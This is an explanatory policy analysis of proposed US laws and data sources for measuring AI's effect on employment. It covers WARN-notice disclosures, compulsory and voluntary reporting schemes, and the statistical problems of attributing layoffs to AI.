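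In this made-up example, one group of firms adopts AI at the start of 2026. The figures are new hires per 100 workers.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopted AI | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Firms that did not | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| Gap | 2 | 5 | 8 |

In 2026, the AI users hired 8 more people per 100 workers than the other firms. But they were already hiring 5 more in 2025, before they adopted AI, so at most 3 of the 8 look like an effect of AI. This calculation, which economists call difference-in-differences, removes any constant gap between the two groups and anything that affected both equally, such as a rise in interest rates.

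The 2024 figures suggest that even 3 is too many. The gap also grew by 3 between 2024 and 2025, when neither group had adopted AI. If the adopters were already growing faster and kept doing so, the gap would have reached 8 without any effect from AI. Wage records go back many years, so researchers could check for earlier trends like this, which they could not do with a new survey alone.

Growing firms may well adopt AI first. Goldschlag cites research that found AI use was concentrated among large firms and young ones, and that AI users were more productive and paid higher wages. Researchers can compare firms of similar size, age, industry and past growth, but they can't see everything a manager knew when deciding to adopt. Perhaps the adopters in the example had just won large contracts and would have hired 25 people per 100 workers without AI. In that case, AI reduced their hiring by 3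 people per 100 workers, even though their hiring rose.

Adding occupations to the records would make the comparison much more informative. Suppose hiring of programmers under 26 fell from 4 per 100 workers to 2 at firms that adopted AI, while those firms hired more people for other jobs and the non-adopters' hiring of young programmers stayed the same. Faster growth at the adopters would not easily explain the drop. This would be strong evidence that AI was the cause, but not proof, because the adopters might have moved programming abroad or given it to contractors at the same time.

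The comparison also depends on knowing when each firm adopted AI. When the Census Bureau broadened its BTOS question in November 2025, a firm that had used AI for marketing for two years could have changed its answer from no to yes. A linked file would then show it adopting AI that month, two years late. The comparison would also understate the harm to workers if adopters took customers from non-adopters, because AI would then have caused part of the non-adopters' fall in hiring.

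Researchers have already used linked records this way in Denmark. Palagashvili cites Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found little effect on earnings or hours at workplaces that adopted AI. A similar American study could test whether that also holds for young workers in the most exposed jobs.

### Privacy and access for researchers

A file that combined people's pay and occupations with their employers' use of AI would be sensitive. When BLS collects information for statistical purposes under a pledge of confidentiality, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act allows it to use that information only for those purposes. An employee who knowingly discloses identifiable information to an unauthorized person faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

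Agencies also have to avoid accidentally revealing confidential information. If a county has only one hospital, a table showing how many nurses its hospitals hired would disclose that hospital's hiring. Adding occupation and AI use to the published figures would create many more groups this small, so some of the most useful detail would be available only to researchers with access to the confidential records.

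Researchers can apply to use such records through Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, secure facilities for approved projects. Rogers, who has been through the process, told senators that long approval times, inconsistent rules on what researchers may publish and limited capacity to link federal and state data all delay research.

Hickenlooper's office lists wider access for researchers among the bill's provisions, but section 104 requires only a report. BLS would have a year to collect proposals and assess their value, risk and cost. It could recommend a remote-access system for researchers or the use of the National Secure Data Service, a demonstration project at the National Science Foundation. Rogers asked senators to specify what they want, such as more capacity at the data centers, faster agreements or money for linking state and federal records. Faster approval would probably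 help soonest, because it would give researchers quicker access to records that already exist.

### People who work for themselves

Even complete wage records would miss people who left a company to freelance, a weakness Palagashvili also sees in payroll data. She found that among management analysts, many of whom are consultants, the share working for themselves without employees rose from 5.6 percent in 2022–2023 to 7 percent in early 2026, while total employment in the occupation grew.

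The Census Bureau publishes frequent figures on applications for the tax identification numbers that new businesses use. It links past applications to its records of employers, which lets it flag applications likely to lead to businesses with staff. Palagashvili wants it to link applications to its records of businesses without employees as well, so that it could also flag likely one-person businesses. She says the underlying data already exist.

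Business applications would give an early sign of a shift toward self-employment, but they wouldn't show how many people had made the change, because some applicants never start a business and others apply while keeping their jobs. Tax filings that report contractors' income would show who earned money from self-employment, but researchers may have to wait a year or more to use them.

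## Can employers say reliably that AI caused a layoff?

Linked records would let researchers estimate AI's effect on jobs without relying on employers' views of the cause. Two Senate bills would instead have employers report AI's role themselves. The PREPARE Act would add a statement about AI to the WARN notices that companies already send before large layoffs, and the Job Impacts Clarity Act would create a quarterly report. An employer can usually say whether AI now does some of the work of the people it laid off, but it is much harder to say how many of them would have kept their jobs without AI. Employers also have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role.

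### Which layoffs a WARN notice covers

The federal WARN Act of 1988 applies to employers with 100 or more employees that lay off at least 50 people at a single site, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025). They must give 60 days' notice to the workers and to state and local officials, which gives workers time to look for another job and local agencies time to help them. The employers do not have to give a reason for the layoffs.

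Many job losses never produce a notice. A company that cuts 40 people at each of five sites lays off 200 workers without reaching the threshold at any site. Equitable Growth adds that the notices leave out remote workers, independent contractors and people at smaller employers. These are serious gaps for measuring AI's effects, because freelance translators and customer service staff who work from home do the kind of work that AI can take over. Employers send the notices to state and local governments, and no federal agency receives them.

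### What section 204 of the PREPARE Act would add

Section 204 would apply when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff. As the U.S. Senate bill stood when its sponsors introduced it, the employer's notice would then have to:

- say that AI was a substantial factor
- describe the type of AI and how the employer used it
- estimate the percentage of the job losses that were due to AI
- list any steps the employer took to retrain workers before the layoff

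Employers would need to give only a good-faith statement, including a good-faith estimate of the percentage. They need some such protection because there is often no exact figure, but it would also make a low estimate hard to challenge.

The section mentions only mass layoffs, which the WARN Act treats separately from plant closings. A company that closed a call center and moved the work to AI would have to send a notice, but apparently would not have to mention AI in it.

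The Labor Department would have 300 days after the bill became law to explain how employers should decide whether AI was a substantial factor and how to estimate the percentage. The requirement would start one year after the bill became law, so employers might have only 65 days to study the guidance. Some of the first notices would probably describe layoffs that companies had planned before the guidance came out.

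The Labor Department would write the instructions for the notices, but section 204 doesn't require employers or states to send the notices to the department. To produce a national count, it would have to gather them from every state. Another part of the bill suggests "AI-related mass-layoff reports" as a subject for a forecasting competition, but nobody could score the forecasts unless someone had compiled the reports. Congress could fix this by requiring employers to send the department a copy of each notice.

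A notice that does not mention AI would also be ambiguous. AI might have played no part in the layoff or too small a part to count as substantial, or the employer might not have considered the question. Requiring a yes-or-no answer would at least rule out the last possibility.

### What the Job Impacts Clarity Act would count

The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would cover every publicly traded company and federal agency. The Labor Department would have 180 days to write rules on which private companies must also report, taking account of their size and importance to employment. Within 30 days after each quarter, these employers would report four numbers:

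- people they laid off because AI had taken over their work
- people they hired because they had brought in AI
- posts they decided not to fill because AI had taken over the work
- people they were retraining because of AI

Each count would include only cases "substantially due" to AI, a phrase the bill does not define. BLS would publish a summary and the underlying data within 60 days of the end of each quarter. Every other quarter, the Labor Department would analyze the net effect. In June 2026, Representatives Steven Horsford and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Delegate James Moylan, a Republican from Guam, introduced a companion bill with the same four counts, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026).

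| | PREPARE Act, section 204 | Job Impacts Clarity Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Employers that must send a WARN notice for a mass layoff | Public companies, federal agencies and some private companies |
| When | Before a mass layoff | Every quarter |
| Test | AI was a "substantial factor" | Change was "substantially due" to AI |
| What they estimate | Percentage of job losses due to AI | Numbers of people and posts |
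| Hiring and unfilled posts | Not covered | Covered |
| Who receives it | Workers, state and local officials | Labor Department |

The Clarity Act would produce much broader data. An employer that laid off ten people would have to report them, and one that shrank by not replacing people who left would have to report the unfilled posts. The count of unfilled posts would be especially useful because Equitable Growth finds that no existing source shows when firms cut jobs through attrition.

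Employers would have to report their industry, but not the occupations or ages of the people affected. The reports could show that banks had left 5,000 posts unfilled, but not whether those posts were for junior analysts or branch staff. So the reports would not settle the dispute about young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

The bill is also unclear about confidentiality. It requires the Labor Department to protect private companies' proprietary information but not public companies', and it requires publication of the data behind each report. BLS might therefore have to publish a public company's numbers under the company's name. The bill also allows the department to collect the numbers through an existing survey, where BLS normally promises to keep individual answers confidential. Employers would probably answer a confidential survey differently from a request whose answers could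 be published.

### What happened when New York asked

New York was the first state to ask about automation in WARN notices. Its rules cover employers with 50 or more employees, so they reach some layoffs that the federal law misses. An employer must generally give notice if it lays off at least 25 full-time workers who make up a third of the staff at a site, or at least 250 workers regardless of their share. The state requires 90 days' notice, compared with 60 under federal law (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*).

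In March 2025, New York's labor department added a checkbox to its layoff notice form asking whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks it must name the technology. After almost a year, the department had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none listed AI as the reason (Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*). By May 2026, still no employer had attributed layoffs to AI or automation in a notice. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), published in December, mentions none either.

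AI may have caused few mass layoffs in New York. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) notes that employers gave other reasons, such as bankruptcy, relocation, the end of a contract or the sale of the business. The Census Bureau's business survey also makes a low number plausible, since only about 4 in 1,000 firms said that AI had reduced their employment. At that rate, among 162 typical firms, fewer than one would report a reduction. But firms that carry out mass layoffs are more likely than typical firms to be large companies that use AI.

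Employers may also have cut jobs by hiring fewer people instead of laying anyone off. In a New York Fed survey of firms in New York and northern New Jersey, very few reported layoffs caused by AI, but some had scaled back hiring because of it.

The form may also discourage employers from mentioning AI. Gutstein and Uddin describe the checkbox as mandatory, but New York added it without changing its WARN statute. National Law Review says that employers may wonder whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, and whether automation must be the only reason for the layoffs or can be one of several. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

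The absence of any reports is hard to trust because the question covers far more than AI. A warehouse that replaced packers with robots or a store that installed self-checkout machines should tick the same box. It seems unlikely that such technologies contributed to none of the more than 750 layoffs, so the result is better evidence that the form does not work well than that automation had no effect.

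### How Challenger counts job cuts

Companies give a very different impression in public. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly tally of the job cuts that US employers announce. Giella reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January through November 2026, or 21 percent of the total. The figure was 54,694 in the same months of 2025. Total announced cuts fell by 41 percent between the two periods, to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*.

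The tally records the reasons employers give in their announcements and does not independently measure what caused each cut, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). If a company blames both weak demand and AI, its announcement may not show how many job cuts to attribute to each. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market data company Lightcast, told the publication that she saw no sign in labor data of AI replacing workers en masse.

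The tally also counts planned job cuts rather than completed ones. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Some of those workers may retire before then, and the company could change its plans.

The number of job cuts that companies attribute to AI varies erratically from month to month. Companies attributed 28 percent of November's 75,321 cuts to AI, or about 21,000 jobs, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Human Resources Director puts the AI total through July at 112,713, which leaves fewer than 9,000 for August, September and October combined. It is more likely that a few large announcements account for much of each month's figure than that AI's effect on employment faded for three months and then returned.

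The tally makes New York's result even more surprising. In the first 11 months of 2025, employers cited AI for about 4.7 percent of announced cuts nationwide. At that rate, New York employers would have cited AI for about 1,300 of the 28,300 job losses in their WARN notices. Layoffs by technology companies in other states could explain some of the difference, but companies also tend to give different reasons in announcements than on government forms.

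### One layoff, several honest answers

Even an employer trying to be completely accurate could struggle to fill in the percentage that section 204 requires. Suppose a retailer employs 200 people at one site to answer 10,000 customer calls a day, or 50 calls each. Sales fall, and calls drop by a quarter to 7,500. At about the same time, the retailer installs a chatbot that handles a third of all calls, leaving 5,000 for the staff. It now needs only 100 people, so it lays off the other 100.

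| How the retailer might reason | Jobs lost to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| The fall in sales alone would have cost 50 jobs, so the chatbot cost the other 50 | 50 | 50% |
| The chatbot alone would have cost 67 jobs, so the fall in sales cost the other 33 | 67 | 67% |
| If sales had held up, we would have let people leave gradually and laid off nobody | 0 | 0% |
| Without the chatbot, we would have kept everyone until sales recovered | 100 | 100% |

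The first two answers differ because both causes affect the same calls. At the old volume, the chatbot would have handled about 3,333 calls a day, the work of 67 people. At the new volume, it handles 2,500, the work of 50. Both calculations are correct. An outsider has almost no way to check the last two answers, because they depend on what managers would have done in circumstances that never arose.

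The Labor Department's guidance could set one method for all employers, such as averaging the first two answers, which would give 58 percent here. Notices would then be easier to compare, but they would still be inaccurate if the underlying estimates were poor. The retailer can at least count the calls its chatbot handles. A software company whose engineers all work somewhat faster with AI has no such simple measure, and its managers may not know whether they could have cut the same staff without AI.

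The Clarity Act would create a different problem because it asks for a number of people. The retailer might report all 100, on the grounds that AI contributed to every layoff. It might report 50, although it could not say which 50. A manager who thought the fall in sales was the real reason could report none.

These differences could be large enough to hide any real trend. If ten companies each made the same layoff as the retailer, their combined total could be anywhere from 0 to 1,000 without anyone lying. Averaging many reports might not help either, because employers may all err in the same direction.

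### The jobs that never appear

Suppose sales recover a year later. Customers again make 10,000 calls a day, but the chatbot still handles a third of them, so the retailer needs 133 people and hires 33 more. This time, the chatbot is the only reason the other 67 jobs do not come back. Yet the retailer has laid nobody off, so it has no WARN notice to send. The old notice might still list AI as the cause of half of the original layoff, or of none of it.

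The Clarity Act's count of unfilled posts would probably miss these jobs too. It covers only posts that somebody held at some point in the previous quarter, and these had been empty for a year. It would also exclude a post that became vacant in January if the company decided only in August to leave it empty. A new company that uses AI to run with 10 employees instead of 30 would have no unfilled posts to report either.

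Graduate hiring is less clear. A bank that normally hires 50 graduates each fall might hire 40 because AI now does some of their work. If last year's graduates have moved up to other roles, the bank could report ten of their old posts as unfilled. It could also say that it sets the size of each graduate class separately and so has no vacancies to report. The evidence so far suggests slower hiring more than layoffs, so the bill would need to settle such cases to capture much of AI's possible effect on young workers. For example, it could ask employers how many entry-level workers they hired in the quarter and in the same quarter a year earlier. Employers already have those numbers and would not have to explain them.

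### Reasons to hide AI's role and reasons to exaggerate it

Companies often want investors to believe that AI is saving money, but they do not want workers and customers to blame them for replacing people. Fortune (2024) gives the example of UPS, whose chief executive linked the largest layoffs in the company's history partly to new technology, including AI. A UPS spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers and that executives had not explicitly connected it to the layoffs.

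Some large companies have since become more direct. Amazon's chief executive wrote that the company expected generative AI to reduce its corporate workforce over the next few years, according to the NYC Comptroller's *This Report Was Not AI-Generated*. Oracle said in its latest annual report that deploying AI had reduced its workforce. Oracle let go of around 21,000 people worldwide in a year, according to Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*, but that figure does not show how many lost their jobs because of AI.

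A company may also blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, which critics call "AI-washing." Investors would probably rather hear that a company needs fewer people because of new technology than that it hired too many or is losing customers. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI-washing explains why people believe AI is replacing software engineers, and cites New York's disclosures as part of his evidence.

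New York's result supports the idea that companies attribute layoffs to AI more readily in public than on official forms, but it cannot show which account is true. A company might exaggerate AI's role to its investors, or it might tell them the truth and leave the box on the form empty to avoid attention from regulators, unions and reporters.

Both New York's form and section 204 give employers an incentive not to report AI's role in a layoff. In New York, an employer that ticks the box has to name the technology. Under section 204, an employer that cites AI would have to describe it, estimate its share of the job losses and say what retraining it had offered. An employer that decided AI was not a substantial factor would not have to do any of this. Asking every employer about retraining, whatever the cause of the layoff, would remove part of this incentive.

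Enforcement could also make employers' reports more reliable. New York labor officials often contact employers about their notices and sometimes audit them, lawyers at the firm Jackson Lewis told Bloomberg Law. One of them, Felice Ekelman, said officials could interview the affected workers. Call center staff would probably know that a chatbot had taken over some of their calls, though not whether their employer would have laid them off without it. Such checks can expose an employer that leaves out its use of AI, but they cannot show whether the right estimate was 40 percent or 60.

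### The case for asking anyway

Supporters of disclosure do not need every answer to be exact. When Warner introduced the Clarity Act, he argued that "good policy starts with good data" and said the bill would show which jobs AI was eliminating and where new ones were appearing (Urwin (2025), in *Is AI Actually Killing Jobs?*). The bill would not collect data on occupations, so it would show this only by industry. Jacobs made a more modest case for the House version, arguing that nobody yet knows when, how or how much AI will change work, so Congress needs more information before it legislates. Hawley is more certain that AI is already replacing American workers, and he cites predictions that it could raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years.

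Roberta Reardon, New York's labor commissioner, valued the information because it would come from employers and could help the state decide what training to offer. This is the best argument for disclosure. Employers know which AI systems they installed and which tasks those systems took over, and government has few other ways to find out. If a large insurer told officials that AI now processed its routine claims, the local workforce board would have two months to prepare for the claims handlers losing their jobs. It would not need to know whether AI caused 50 or 67 percent of the layoff.

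The AI policy research organization GovAI's review of six bills, *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, is more doubtful, treating it as an open question whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. It also warns that if lawmakers overestimate job losses from AI, they may spend money in the wrong places, and if they underestimate them, workers may not get help in time.

Lawmakers could mistakenly conclude from New York's zero that there is no problem, or from Challenger's 142,393 that there is a large one. Biased figures would still show the trend if employers always hid or exaggerated AI's role to the same degree. But companies' willingness to talk about AI has changed since UPS backed away from the subject in 2024, so some of the 160 percent rise in Challenger's figure may come from that change and not from additional job losses.

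Disclosure rules would therefore work better if they required more facts and fewer judgments about causes. The government could ask employers what AI system they introduced and when, which tasks the system took over, and how many people did that work before and after. A bill in New York's legislature would require some of this information by making employers describe the tasks they planned to automate and name the AI system's supplier. Researchers could then compare the answers with wage records and with data from similar companies that did not adopt AI. The retailer's call counts would be more useful to them than any percentage its managers chose.

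Other states will soon provide more evidence about what employers are willing to report. Connecticut's law, which took effect in October 2026, requires employers to address in their WARN notices whether job cuts are related to AI or other technological change. In New York, a separate bill would require public companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on workers displaced by AI, jobs they chose not to refill, and hours cut or added because of AI. The legislature passed it in 2026, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by August 27, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

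On September 30, California's governor signed a law that requires employers to say when AI or other automated technology caused a mass layoff, relocation or termination. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law leaves the existing thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties unchanged. It takes effect in July 2027, and the state will publish a summary of the notices every quarter. If companies with staff in both California and New York cite AI in one state but not the other for similar layoffs, the difference will probably come from the forms and how the states enforce them.

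## Would private companies share the data that government lacks?

AI developers, payroll firms and job sites already share some of what they know about work, but each decides what to publish and when. Two Senate bills would give companies a regular way to send data to the Labor Department, but taking part would be voluntary. Section 202 of the PREPARE Act is open to almost any private company, while the Workforce Transparency Act is mainly for companies that provide AI and for their larger customers.

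### What companies know that surveys do not

A worker who answers a survey about AI has to remember what they used it for. The AI's developer has each request and the time it arrived, so it can see changes that a yes-or-no survey question would miss. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, published on December 2, 2026, reports that business users' requests to large reasoning models, which people mostly use for harder problems, tripled in seven months.

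But a developer often doesn't know the user's occupation and has no record of whether the user's employer is hiring. Payroll firms' files can show each worker's age, job title and pay every month, which let the Stanford researchers follow young workers at ADP's clients, but the files don't normally show who uses AI.

Job sites have data on employers' hiring plans before anyone starts work. An advertisement gives the job title, the place, the skills required and sometimes the pay, so a drop in openings for junior programmers could appear in this data months before it appeared in wage records. But the number of advertisements can differ from the number of hires, because an employer can hire ten people through one advertisement, or leave it up after deciding to hire nobody.

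Freelance marketplaces also have data on people whom wage records miss. OpenAI worked with one of them, Upwork, on *Work at the Frontier*, a study of freelancing published in November 2026. The study found that demand for freelance services was shifting, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours.

The most useful data would show AI use and hiring at the same employer. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) does this for Anthropic. By August, AI agents there were working about six hours for every hour that employees worked. While agents' hours were growing fast, junior posts made up a smaller share of the technical jobs Anthropic was hiring for. This is close to the comparison that Palagashvili wants for the whole economy. But Anthropic builds AI and uses it far more heavily than most employers, and a single company's hiring can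 change for many reasons.

### How AI companies sort conversations into work tasks

People don't tell a chatbot which occupation their request belongs to, so the companies use AI to work it out. For its January report on the economics of AI use, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymized transcripts, such as whether a conversation was for work, study or personal use.

*Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), an earlier report in the same OpenAI series, used a more elaborate method. It drew on more than 800,000 work-related messages from the individual accounts of people in the US whose occupations OpenAI knew from their ChatGPT Business accounts.

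Suppose a salesperson asks ChatGPT to work out the profit on a deal. A model first matches the message to a broad work activity in O*NET and then to a more detailed one, such as calculating financial data. The researchers then check whether O*NET links that activity, or a very similar one, to sales jobs. If it does, the message counts as work within the person's own occupation; otherwise, it counts as work from another occupation. Activities that most occupation groups share, such as writing emails, go into a separate "generic" category.

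On this method, 61.5 percent of messages were generic, 21.8 percent concerned the user's own occupation and 16.8 percent concerned another one. The report's best-known figure, 43.5 percent, leaves out the generic messages:

16.8 ÷ (16.8 + 21.8) = 43.5 percent

Both figures are correct, but someone who read only the second might think that nearly half of people's work-related requests fall outside their occupation, when about one in six does.

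The result also depends on O*NET's sometimes outdated job descriptions. If designers were already writing marketing copy before ChatGPT and O*NET had not recorded it, the study would treat that as work from another occupation. It classified 75 percent of designers' non-generic messages that way. Chin and Richmond acknowledge that they do not know how the same people would have divided their work without AI. They also do not know whether anyone used the answers. Because they count messages, a person who sends 50 short requests has ten times the influence of a person who sends five long ones.

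Without information on users' occupations, it's easy to mistake the task someone does with AI for their job. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) linked a survey of Claude users to samples of their conversations. Managers made up 23 percent of the respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4 percent of Claude sessions. Anthropic thinks managers are using Claude for other work. A restaurant manager who builds a website, for example, would look like a web developer in data sorted by task.

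Different companies' figures are also hard to compare. TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT* describes a Google report that found activity on its Gemini chatbot in occupations that account for more than 88 percent of US employment, but the median occupation passed Google's threshold for only 21 percent of its tasks. This figure can't be converted into OpenAI's, because Google measured the share of an occupation's tasks that people bring to AI, while OpenAI measured the share of messages that fall outside the sender's occupation.

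Companies also change their methods. Anthropic's earlier index reports used seven-day samples of conversations, and the June report switched to sampling every day. The change gives more detail but makes the results harder to compare with older ones.

AI companies already publish a lot. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) released downloadable data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, and Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyzed 207,000 research sessions. A federal program would therefore be most useful for setting common definitions.

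### How the two voluntary schemes compare

The table is based on section 202 of the PREPARE Act and the U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), both as introduced.

| | PREPARE Act, section 202 | Workforce Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | AI developers, companies that operate AI, and "other private entities" | AI providers, and customers with negotiated contracts |
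| Data | Anonymized data on AI adoption or use in the workforce | Aggregated data, such as AI use by task, place and age group |
| Period | Not specified | At least 91 days old; up to two past years in the first submission |
| Limits on government use | Statistics only; no regulatory enforcement or antitrust action | No similar limit |
| Freedom of Information Act requests | Exempt | Exempt |
| Incentive or protection | Public roster of participants that agree to appear on it | Agencies may not hold a refusal to take part against a company |
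| False data | No specific penalty | Court order against knowing and willful misrepresentation |
| Publication | At least every six months, unless the secretary of labor finds that it would do more harm than good | Public database and a yearly report to Congress |
| Money authorized | $7 million for fiscal years 2026–2030 | None |

Researchers can learn more from anonymized data than from aggregated data. An anonymized file can still have a separate row for each business, without its name, so researchers could compare large firms with small ones or check whether a few heavy users account for most of the total. Aggregated data contain only totals for categories chosen in advance. They are safer, though, because an anonymized row describing a 900-bed hospital in a rural state could still identify the hospital.

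Payroll firms and job sites could join the PREPARE Act's program, but it covers only data on AI adoption or use, which payroll records may not include. Section 104 of the U.S. Senate bill suits them better because its pilot series on moves between occupations could draw on payroll data. The Workforce Transparency Act names four kinds of data, covering AI use by task, by place, by age group and over time, but none on jobs, hiring or pay.

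Payroll firms and job sites also sell data, so they may not want to give it away. The PREPARE Act allows data-licensing agreements, which could include payment. But the department would have to run the whole program on $7 million over five years, or $1.4 million a year.

Contracts could leave a large gap in the second scheme's data. The Workforce Transparency Act bars a company from submitting anything that its contracts prohibit it from disclosing, or that it has promised to protect in its own policies. Large employers often negotiate such terms with their AI suppliers, so the data might cover individual users much better than big corporate customers. A small business with an ordinary subscription has no negotiated contract, but it could take part only if it counted as a company that "deploys" AI, a word the bill does not define.

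Under the 91-day rule, the figures would take longer to appear than those from the Census Bureau's business survey. A company could not report its January figures until early May. The two-year limit on past data would also disappoint researchers. A company that joined in January 2027 could go back only to January 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, so its data would not help settle when young workers' employment began to fall.

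The Workforce Transparency Act's "adverse inference" clause protects only companies that decline to submit data. An adverse inference here means assuming that a company that stays silent has something to hide. FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* also describes the clause this way, but *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026 Section-by-section* (2026), a summary from Sen. Mark Warner's office, describes it as covering a company's participation. A company that submits an embarrassing figure gets no similar protection, although the department could not publish the figure under the company's name. The PREPARE Act better protects companies that share data, because agencies could not use the data against them.

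The Labor Department could ask a court for an order against a company that deliberately misrepresented its figures. But the department would first have to discover the misrepresentation, and the bill gives it no power to inspect the underlying records. An honest mistake in sorting messages would not count as a violation.

Under the Workforce Transparency Act, the Bureau of Labor Statistics would set up a working group on publishing labor data that combine age with occupation, to learn how AI affects people early in their careers. This part of the act does not depend on companies. If the group succeeded, it could do more to settle the dispute about young workers than the companies' usage figures would.

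### Who supports the Workforce Transparency Act

Sen. Mark Warner introduced the bill with Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina. *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026), from Warner's office, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, among its supporters. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the Stanford payroll study, also supports the bill.

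Chan Park, who heads OpenAI's policy work in the US and Canada, said the bill would help give people "a clearer, privacy-preserving picture of how AI is actually being used". Microsoft's Fred Humphries said the data were critical to understanding how companies deploy AI, how productivity improves and where new jobs appear, and neither statement mentions job losses.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supports the bill for almost the opposite reason. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that more than 100,000 Americans had already lost their jobs to AI-driven layoffs and that this number would grow. He called the bill an important first step but added that "we cannot stop there".

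A voluntary scheme needs companies to take part, and their support makes that more likely. Their support is also a reason for suspicion, because they could leave when they liked and withhold anything covered by their own confidentiality policies, and their data would be published only in combined totals.

The bill's opening findings also fit the industry's view. They state that AI's most immediate effects are on tasks, skills and ways of working, and that AI is improving productivity. The evidence so far broadly supports the first point. But it is odd for a bill meant to find out how AI affects workers to begin with an answer, especially when the data it names cover tasks but not jobs. Warner does not seem to think voluntary data is enough, since he also sponsors the Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make reporting compulsory.

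### If only satisfied firms take part

Companies that are happy with AI have more reason to share their results than companies that regret buying it, and this can have a large effect on the figures. In this made-up example, 1,000 firms use AI, and each started the year with 100 workers.

| | Software firms | Retailers |
|---|---|---|
| Pleased with AI | 100 firms, staff up 8% | 400 firms, staff up 2% |
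| Disappointed with AI | 100 firms, staff down 4% | 400 firms, staff down 6% |
| Firms that send data | 80, all pleased | 80, all pleased |

Across all 1,000 firms, staff numbers fell by an average of 1.2 percent. But the 160 firms that sent data grew by an average of 5 percent.

Part of the error comes from having too many software firms. They make up half of the reports but only a fifth of all the firms. Statisticians can correct this by reweighting, which means counting each retailer's report more heavily and each software firm's less:

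(0.2 × 8) + (0.8 × 2) = 3.2 percent

The reweighted estimate is closer, but it still shows growth when staff numbers actually fell. Reweighting corrected the mix of industries, which the statisticians could see, but it couldn't make up for the missing disappointed firms because there were no reports from them to count more heavily.

Now suppose a few disappointed firms of each kind do send data, and a random survey shows that half of all firms are disappointed. Statisticians could then give those few reports more weight. If the reporting firms were typical of disappointed firms, the estimate would be correct, a fall of 1.2 percent. But the firms willing to report might be those with the mildest problems. If the disappointed software firms that reported had cut staff by 1 percent instead of 4, and the retailers by 2 percent instead of 6, the reweighted estimate would be growth of 0.7 percent.

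The best check would be to compare firms' reports with wage records, which show how many people each firm employed whether or not it took part. Statisticians could then see whether the reporting firms had grown faster than similar firms that did not report. Removing the firms' names, though, removes the easiest way to match the records. A trusted agency could link the records first and remove the names afterward, but neither bill provides for that.

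The PREPARE Act would require the Labor Department to develop methods to detect and reduce selection bias, and contributors' data would have to come with a description of known gaps. The Workforce Transparency Act has no similar requirements.

In Anthropic's June survey, about 30 percent of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4 percent of US workers. To match the US workforce, each of their answers would have to count for about an eighth of its original weight (4 ÷ 30 = 0.13). That would correct the mix of occupations, but everyone in the sample would still be a Claude user with at least five sessions in the period studied. A construction worker who met that standard is probably not typical of construction workers, and giving that person's answers more weight would not change this.

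In one of the survey's more surprising results, the people who delegated the most work to Claude were also the most optimistic about what AI would do for their pay and job prospects. Delegating work may be good for them, or people who already liked AI may be more willing to delegate. Anthropic says it cannot entirely rule out the second explanation.

Selection can also create a false trend. Suppose one AI company handles 10 million work messages a month, 40 percent of them about coding, and a larger one handles 90 million, 10 percent of them about coding. Together, 13 percent of their messages are about coding. If the smaller company stopped sending data, the figure would fall to 10 percent, and people would appear to be using AI less for coding. Under the Workforce Transparency Act, the public might never learn that a company had left. The PREPARE Act's roster could reveal it, but only if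 the company had agreed to be listed.

### Should AI companies have to report?

A legal requirement would prevent companies from refusing to take part or dropping out when their figures looked bad. It could also override confidentiality terms that a voluntary scheme must respect, and impose a single set of task categories. Under the Workforce Transparency Act, the guidance on standard formats and categories would not be binding.

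Compulsory reporting would not be new, since employers already have to answer the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey and file wage records every quarter. Counting AI requests by task would also require less guesswork than the Job Impacts Clarity Act's reports, because a company would not have to decide whether AI had caused a job loss.

The work involved would depend on who has to report. OpenAI and Anthropic already sort large samples of conversations into work activities, so producing another monthly table would take them relatively little work. A manufacturer whose staff use AI built into a dozen different programs might have no way to count those uses. Congress could avoid most of the burden by limiting the requirement to the largest AI providers. But it would miss companies that run AI, including models that anyone can download, on their own computers, because no outside provider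 sees those requests.

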